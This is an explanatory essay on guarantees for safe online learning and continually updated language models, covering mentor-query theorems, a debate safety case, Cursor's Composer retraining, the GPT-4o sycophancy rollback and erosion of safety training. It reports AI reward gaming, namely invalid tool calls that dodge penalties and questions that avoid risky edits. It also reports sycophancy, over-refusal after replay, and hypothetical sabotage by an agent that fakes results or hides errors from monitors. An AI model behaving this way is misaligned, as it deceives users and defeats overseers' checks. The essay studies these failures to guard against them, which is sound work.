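The number of sections, f, must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With too few sections, the learner can ask about each one. With as many sections as rounds, each wrong guess does so little harm that for L = 1 the learner has at least about a 61 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe even if it is always wrong. The proof sets f to roughly the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of rounds.

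For L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, this gives about 31,600 sections. The learner has about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid one. With 100 million rounds and 10,000 questions, that chance falls to about four in a million. The result holds even if the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance. A learner that must be safe for every possible mentor therefore has to keep asking questions in some fixed share of rounds, however long it runs.

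### When both regret and questions can vanish

The impossibility proof lets the mentor follow a separate rule in each of an unlimited number of sections. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must meet one of two conditions:

- It has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. A class of 1,024 policies has a dimension of at most ten, as the Halving algorithm shows.
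- It has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The inputs must then also be "smooth", meaning that the adversary chooses a distribution for each input that is not too concentrated, and chance picks the input itself.

The second condition covers some classes that the first excludes, such as the rules that answer yes above some threshold between 0 and 1. An adversary that picks each input exactly can force endless mistakes by closing in on the threshold, but random inputs will rarely fall close enough to it to cause a mistake.

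The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Replace the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and give every policy the same weight.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small probability p. Use the answer to lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and look up its action for the current input.
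4. Find the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it is further away than a set threshold, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it.
5. If it is close enough, take the action.

Hedge limits the number of times the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the check limits the loss from each departure. If the learner takes a wrong action, that action must have been the mentor's choice for a nearby input, so its payoff falls short of the mentor's by at most L times the threshold. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times this maximum loss.

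Suppose there are ten policies (including the mentor's), two actions, inputs between 0 and 1, and L = 1. The table gives the proof's bounds for this case, with p and the threshold set as in the theorem.

| Planned rounds | Chance of a random question | Threshold, and largest cost of a mistake | Expected mistakes, at most | Total added risk, at most | Share of rounds with a question, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
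| 1 million | 10% | 0.0001 | 461 | 0.046 | 12% |
| 1 billion | 3.2% | 0.000001 | 4,605 | 0.0046 | 3.4% |

The longer run allows ten times as many mistakes, but each does a hundredth as much harm. The learner can use the stricter threshold because the questions it causes are spread over a thousand times as many rounds.

These rates get much worse as the number of input features grows, because the learner needs far more answers to have one near every input. With n features, the theorem's bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten features and a constant factor of 1, the bound would reach 0.01 only after 10⁴² rounds.

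Local generalization, or another assumption in its place, is essential. If every departure from the mentor's policy were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible unless the learner constantly asks the mentor questions, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

### What it means for total regret to tend to zero

Total risk can tend to zero as the planned length of a run increases, even though it cannot fall during a run. A learner that will run for a billion rounds is more cautious from the first round than one that will run for a million, so its total risk is lower at the end.

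The learner must therefore know T in advance. Plaut and colleagues suggest the doubling trick when T is unknown, but the total then still includes the risk taken in the first block. In the example above, a learner could start with a block of a billion rounds and make each later block twice as long as the one before. Its total added risk would stay below about 0.022 forever but would not tend to zero.

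### Actions with permanent effects

The model so far includes only one kind of permanent harm and no reward for useful actions. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the next state and may make some states unreachable. Nobody resets the learner after a mistake. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the learner's, in separate runs from the same start.

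The proof has three steps:

1. Take an ordinary online learning algorithm and let it see the right answer in only a random share of the rounds.
2. Add the check for unfamiliar inputs. The total added risk of catastrophe then tends to zero as the planned run gets longer.
3. Show that any algorithm that can guarantee such a low risk also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

For the third step, the proof treats any departure from the states that the mentor's action would have led to as a possible catastrophe. If the total risk of such departures is at most R, the learner goes through much the same states as the mentor with probability at least 1 − R. A departure can reduce the reward by at most 1 per round for the rest of the run, so over T rounds the lost reward is at most about T × R. If R is 0.01 over a million rounds, the loss is at most about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. The average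 loss shrinks with longer runs only if R does, which is why the second step needs the total risk to tend to zero.

Over T rounds with n features, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the constant factor is 1, a million rounds give about 0.03 of each per round for one feature and 0.53 for ten. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first guarantee of its kind for an unlimited number of states. Earlier results assumed a finite number, so the learner could eventually ask about every state.

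They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs to know the class that contains the mentor's policy, and searching a finite approximation of that class can take a lot of computation. It must also measure perfectly how far a new input is from earlier ones, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem. If the detector wrongly treats a dangerous input as familiar, the theorem no longer limits the harm. Data collected before the learner starts could reduce the number of questions, but the current theorem does not use such data.

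A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that can abstain instead, and acts only when it can be sure an error would not be catastrophic. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the learner's expected regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Sublinear regret is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the learner then has no safe way to discover which actions are useful.

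### Decisions with low stakes

Another approach is to use a model only where no small number of decisions can do much damage, and to correct its mistakes by retraining. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, argues that online training can then deal with changes in the inputs. The model may do badly for a while after a change, but developers can retrain it on the new cases before the harm becomes serious, so they do not have to anticipate every unusual case. On this view, the main remaining difficulty in aligning the model, which means making it act as its developers intend, is finding a good enough training objective.

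Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, and let k be the number of decisions the model makes before training on their results affects it. The goal is for the total value to fall short of an aligned model's by at most order

ρk√T.

If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant factor is 1, the shortfall after a million decisions is at most 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. If k is 1,000, the bound is 1 per decision, which is no better than assuming every decision does the maximum harm. Slow retraining can therefore make the guarantee uninformative even if each decision matters little.

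The argument allows for irreversible mistakes, as long as the permanent loss is small. Christiano measures a decision by the expected value of everything that follows if an aligned model takes over immediately afterwards, so the measure includes any permanent damage. The losses from individual decisions add up to the whole difference in value between the actual run and an aligned one, because the intermediate values cancel.

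The argument has three main premises, and each can fail. One is that the stakes are low, which requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. An agent with access to critical infrastructure might not meet this condition.

It also assumes a perfect training objective that gives the true value of each decision. Often nobody can know that value until years later, so Christiano asks only that the model do as well in expectation as an aligned model would, given what is known at the time. A bad objective is dangerous even when each decision is minor. He warns that the world could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Retraining cannot correct harm that the objective does not measure.

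The √T bound requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Christiano replies that imperfect training should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, and that a fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He thinks the experiments he knows of are consistent with this view, but his argument is not a proof. The best model that training can find can also change over time, and bounds on dynamic regret get weaker the more it changes.

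### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer could use the low-stakes argument for an AI agent that is better than people at some research tasks. The agent does research for an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

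The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works on it for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. People may be unable to judge the work directly, so two AI systems debate whether an answer or action is right. A model of human judgement decides the winner, and the developers use the result as the reward for training. The debates and the training continue while the agent is in use.

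The safety case rests on four claims.

| Claim | Main support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to debate almost as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement, and tests show that the model has not left better strategies untried | The model could avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, and no reliable test for this exists yet |
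| A model that debates this well is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of the human judges | A debater might win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find, or judges might share a bias |
| The error rate stays below ε during use | Retraining continues as the cases change | Retraining comes after the errors, so a model that only pretended to be aligned could do harm first |
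| An error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm | Sabotage would take many bad actions, and regular resets make it harder to coordinate them | The model could save its errors for the moments when they do the most damage |

The last objection matters because an error rate is an average. Suppose each task takes 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 per cent and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The agent makes ten errors per task on average, so if errors were independent, it would almost never make 50 in one task. But if it made all its errors in one-fifth of the tasks, it could make 50 in each of those and sabotage them all. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each task. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, but they also rely on the agent being unable to coordinate across resets.

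Errors in the training signal also weaken the regret bound, which becomes

order ρk√T + ρε′T.

The average per decision of the first term shrinks as training continues, but the second term stays at ρε′. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong even after perfect training, more online learning from the same debates cannot lower that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas much AI work uses them to justify deploying an existing system. The debate sketch covers continued training but still depends on developers choosing a low-stakes setting from the start.

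In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail because a few errors could cause a disaster before retraining takes effect. One idea in the sketch is to have the model propose many candidate actions, then debate and train on them before it carries out any of them. This would catch some harmful actions in advance, as a mentor would, but an error that the debates consistently miss could still get through.

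## Large language models updated from their users' responses

The debates in that safety case exist to produce a training reward. Companies that sell language models have a cheaper source of reward, because millions of users respond to the models' answers every day. Retraining on those responses is online learning on a large scale, but it may not meet the premises of the earlier theorems. Between them, the theorems assume that:

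- the loss is a convex function of whatever the learner adjusts;
- the loss that the learner observes is the one that matters;
- the learner's choices do not affect later data;
- the baseline remains available.

No single guarantee needs all of these premises. The Hedge algorithm and release tests, for example, work for non-convex models. But nearly all need the second premise, and Cursor and OpenAI have had trouble meeting it.

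### How common these updates are

Most language models do not learn from conversations as they happen. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* (about the start of 2026) explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they release it. A chatbot that remembers a user's details looks them up in a separate database, and praising it does not change the model. Developers may still use such feedback to train the next version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in the model's first year.

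A few companies update much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one, while most other providers released new models every few months. The start-up Trajectory now sells a similar service. According to MediaPost, Trajectory retrains models weekly and aims to do so hourly or after every interaction. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory has opened its platform to the public, so any company can connect an open model to its own software and retrain the model on the feedback.

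There is less evidence for other products. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post, claims that xAI's model improves weekly from real-world use, but does not specify whether the weights change. In *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 20 models built for particular industries and found that developers rarely had a reusable procedure for updating them. Some companies do retrain their models frequently from use, but this is probably not yet the norm.

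### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described how it applies the same approach to Composer, a model that writes and edits code. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and the editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version.
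2. Convert the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. Release it if the results are good.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. With the improved Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. They support the claim that the method improved the model overall, but not that every release improved it.

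The regression check is the part of this cycle that comes closest to a guarantee for each release. Its strength depends on details that Jackson and colleagues do not give, such as whether it requires evidence of non-inferiority or only the absence of detected harm. If it compares each version only with the incumbent, small losses can also accumulate across updates (bio-creep). With a new version every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, a loss of 0.01 percentage points per update would add up to 17.5 points in a year.

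### What an update can promise without convexity

The proof for online gradient descent used convexity once, to show that the excess loss of xₜ over a comparator u is at most ⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩. This bound can fail when the loss is not convex. Suppose the loss function in every round has two valleys, one at x = −1 with a loss of 0.3 and one at x = 1 with a loss of 0.1. The gradient at x = −1 is zero, so the bound would require the excess loss of 0.2 to be at most 0. A learner that starts there never moves, and after 10,000 rounds its regret is 2,000.

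A weaker guarantee survives. Let F be the expected recorded loss on a fixed distribution of requests, and g its gradient at the current weights. Assume that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, and that the learner estimates it from n independent responses without systematic error. One step with learning rate η then gives

expected new F ≤ F − η‖g‖² + (βη²/2)(‖g‖² + σ²/n),

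where σ² is the variance of an estimate from a single response. With β = 1, η = 0.1, ‖g‖ = 0.1 and σ² = 100, a batch of 10,000 responses ensures an expected improvement of at least 0.0009. With a batch of 100, the bound allows the loss to rise by 0.004. This is consistent with the report by Jackson and colleagues that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches to make progress.

The inequality compares each version of the model with the previous one, but it applies only to the average recorded loss, and the model may converge to a poor local minimum.

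It also needs an unbiased gradient estimate. Cursor trains Tab with policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that earned a high reward. Jain explains that the basic formula is valid only if the actions came from the model being updated. So after each update, Cursor has to show the new version to users before it can calculate the next one. This conflicts with thorough testing. Waiting an extra day for users' responses before each release of Composer would make the cycle almost six times as long.

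### When the recorded reward is wrong

Jain's simplified reward for Tab gives 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only if p exceeds 25 per cent. The model trained with a more complex version of this reward made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, users accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions in total and had fewer interruptions. But acceptance is only a proxy for usefulness, since a programmer may accept code that later turns out to contain a bug.

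In a worse case, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so these calls never earned a negative reward.

This can distort the record. Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of 60 easy tasks and 20 per cent of 40 hard tasks, scoring 1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

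| | Attempts every task | Makes a broken call on every hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 62 | 54 |
| Average reward on the examples kept | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Average reward if broken calls count as failures | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The recorded reward more than triples even though the model completes fewer tasks. A regret bound would still hold for this reward, and the change would pass a release test based on it. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

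In a second, subtler failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and there was no penalty for code it did not write. The share of responses with edits began to fall, which the company noticed through monitoring, and it changed the reward. A simple quality measure, such as the share of edits that users keep, could have hidden the problem. If users keep 90 per cent of 70 safe edits and half of 30 risky ones, they keep 78 of the 100. If the model makes only the safe edits, the share kept rises to 90 per cent, but users keep only 63 edits.

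A flawed reward weakens a regret bound much as wrong verdicts in the debates do. If the recorded loss of every option is within c of its true loss in each round, then

true regret ≤ recorded regret + 2cT.

For Hedge with ten options and 10,000 rounds, an error of 0.05 in each round's reward raises the regret bound from 107 to 1,107. Robust algorithms do not solve this problem, because a flaw in the reward can affect every round.

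Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward. They argue that such exploits are also easier to catch, because real users notice when a model fails to help them, whereas a benchmark would only record a higher score. Their argument is strongest for code, where users can easily tell that a program does not run, and weaker when users like a harmful answer.

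### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

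For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 0.3 higher on user ratings, and each of three changes adds 0.25 to the weight on ratings. With any one change, the flattering answer's total score is 0.125 lower than the frank one's. With all three, it is 0.025 higher, a reversal that testing each change separately would not reveal.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

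The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A non-inferiority test on user ratings would have been the natural guarantee here, and the update would probably have passed. With enough users, the conclusion that ratings had not fallen by more than the margin would even have been correct. A conservative bandit that protected a share of the baseline's ratings would not have blocked the update either. Both methods assume that ratings measure the harm, which was false in this case.

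A separate safety constraint could have blocked the release, but only if OpenAI had been able to measure sycophancy and had set a limit on it. The company afterwards began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The testers' judgement then plays a role similar to the mentor's in the previous section, although no theorem limits how often testers will miss a problem.

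### When updates change later data

In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ordinary regret does not account for these changes either, because it treats the history that the learner created as fixed.

Policy regret, a measure that Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced in 2012, also replaces the history. If the loss in each round can depend on all the choices so far, policy regret against u is

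[ℓ₁(x₁) + ℓ₂(x₁, x₂) + … + ℓ_T(x₁, …, x_T)] − [ℓ₁(u) + ℓ₂(u, u) + … + ℓ_T(u, …, u)].

The second bracket is what would have happened if the learner had chosen u from the start.

Suppose a chatbot's frank answers have a loss of 0.4 and its flattering answers a loss of 0.3. A flattering answer also makes the user less careful, which adds 0.3 to the loss of the next answer, whether frank or flattering. A chatbot that always flatters therefore loses 0.6 in every round after the first. A frank answer in any of those rounds would have lost 0.7, so over 10,000 rounds the chatbot's ordinary regret against frankness is −1,000. If it had been frank throughout, it would have lost only 0.4 per round, so its policy regret is about 2,000. Hedge would move towards flattery, because flattery has the lower loss in every round.

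If the effect of a past choice wears off after a known number of rounds, the learner can keep the same choice for a whole block and compare the averages. In blocks of 100 rounds that follow a change of style, frankness averages 0.403 and flattery 0.597, so the learner now ranks them correctly. Using blocks slows learning. Arora and colleagues show that it turns a regret bound of order √T into a policy regret bound of order T^(2/3). With constants of 1, this raises the bound over a million rounds from 1,000 to 10,000. A company could do the equivalent by running an A/B test that keeps each user on one version for weeks. If a choice can have permanent effects, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret in general, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem shows.

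Performative prediction applies the same idea to repeated retraining. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. The data distribution depends on the model in use, so a developer who retrains on current data fits the new version to users who have adapted to the previous one.

For example, let x be how agreeable a model is and z how agreeable users expect it to be. After each release, expectations settle at z = 0.2 + 0.5x. The loss is

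(x − z)²/2 + 0.1z,

where the second term is the harm from users' growing reliance on agreement. The developer measures the full loss correctly. Each retraining treats z as fixed and therefore sets x equal to it. The first version has x = 0.

| Update | New x | Incumbent's loss in the release test | Candidate's loss in the release test | Loss after users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
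| 2 | 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.038 |

Every candidate beats the incumbent in a perfectly accurate test on current users, yet from the second update onwards each release makes the final result worse. The series converges to x = 0.4, where the loss is back to 0.040 and all the benefit of the first update is lost. Retraining there produces the same model. The best choice is x = 0.2, but it would fail the test because its loss on users who have adapted to 0.4 would be 0.060.

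Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data change little enough when the model changes. In this example, expectations must move by less than x does. Their theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, so it does not cover neural networks. Retraining also converges only to a stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces. Another model may do better once users have adapted to that other model.

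The policy gradient formula in Jain's account similarly treats the distribution of users' codebases as fixed. This is a reasonable approximation over a single two-hour cycle, but over many months, accepted suggestions become part of the code that later versions have to extend.

Learning can still help despite such feedback. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a 2026 comparison of update methods, includes a setting in which an agent's earlier actions in a web application change its later tasks. Two ways of learning from experience both beat the original model there for every length of task series, although the success rate fell as the series got longer.

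### Forgetting and the loss of safety training

A learner's regret is measured only on the cases it receives. If no user asks for a German summary for a month, the model can lose the ability to write one, and the loss adds nothing to its regret until those requests return. Neural networks are prone to such losses, known as catastrophic forgetting, because training on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks rely on.

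*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. One method, GEPA, changed only the model's instructions, not its weights. It raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. Freezing the weights is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if other parts of the system keep changing. The most stable method, which trained each new version to stay close to the previous version's outputs, was the only one to finish with all three scores at or above the original model's. However, methods that protected old behaviour in this way were slow to replace outdated facts.

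Safety training can weaken in the same way. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two open models on three harmless tasks, one after another: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task, and then gave the models 240 harmful requests. Both models' compliance rates rose in every order, on average from 52.1 to 68.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

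The effect of an update depended heavily on the updates before it. Science questions raised Llama's compliance to only 10.4 per cent when they came first, but when they came last the model ended at 47.7 per cent on average. A developer therefore cannot certify a training dataset once and assume that it will stay safe to use. Compliance also rose without varied tasks, by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama after three rounds of training on code alone.

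A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests to each task. One version trained the model on suitable written answers to these requests. Another, called distillation, trained it to match the original model's output scores. The table gives averages over three of the orders, and its refusal figures are for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

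| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay with written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Replay with distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

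Distillation comes closest to meeting the requirement that an update not degrade the model, but that requirement is weak when the baseline is poor. Distillation kept Mistral from getting worse, but Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Written answers almost eliminated harmful compliance but led the model to refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests.

Scores on the three new tasks were similar with and without replay, so tests of those tasks would not have revealed the loss of safety. A test of helpfulness could have been misleading, because without replay Llama refused far fewer harmless requests than before. That would look like a large improvement to anyone who did not also measure its responses to harmful requests.

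These experiments used fixed datasets and fairly small models, and the damage varied between models. In the same test, Gemma-2-9B's average compliance rose only from 2.1 to 8.5 per cent. Learning from users may also cause less forgetting than these figures suggest. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that models forget less when they train on their own current responses, as Composer does, than when they train on text from elsewhere. It also cites evidence that some apparent forgetting is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly. Jackson and colleagues report no measurements of safety training for Composer.

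Replay protects only the behaviour that someone has thought to include. A set of refusals would not necessarily have kept GPT-4o from becoming sycophantic.

### Keeping a baseline

The GPT-4o rollback worked because OpenAI still had the previous version and could serve it to everyone within a day. For companies that build on another developer's model, a fallback can be harder to maintain. Jiang and colleagues explain that when a new foundation model comes out, these companies can either keep the old one and accept its limits, or move to the new one and rebuild the specialised abilities they had added. After a move, the old specialised model is a useful baseline only if the company can still run it, and comparing the two requires tests that work for both.

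Access can also end for commercial reasons. OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's use of its models on 12 November 2026. According to Engadget, OpenAI announced a temporary extension that day but has not said when it will end. A company in this position could lose its baseline even if all its own updates had passed every test.
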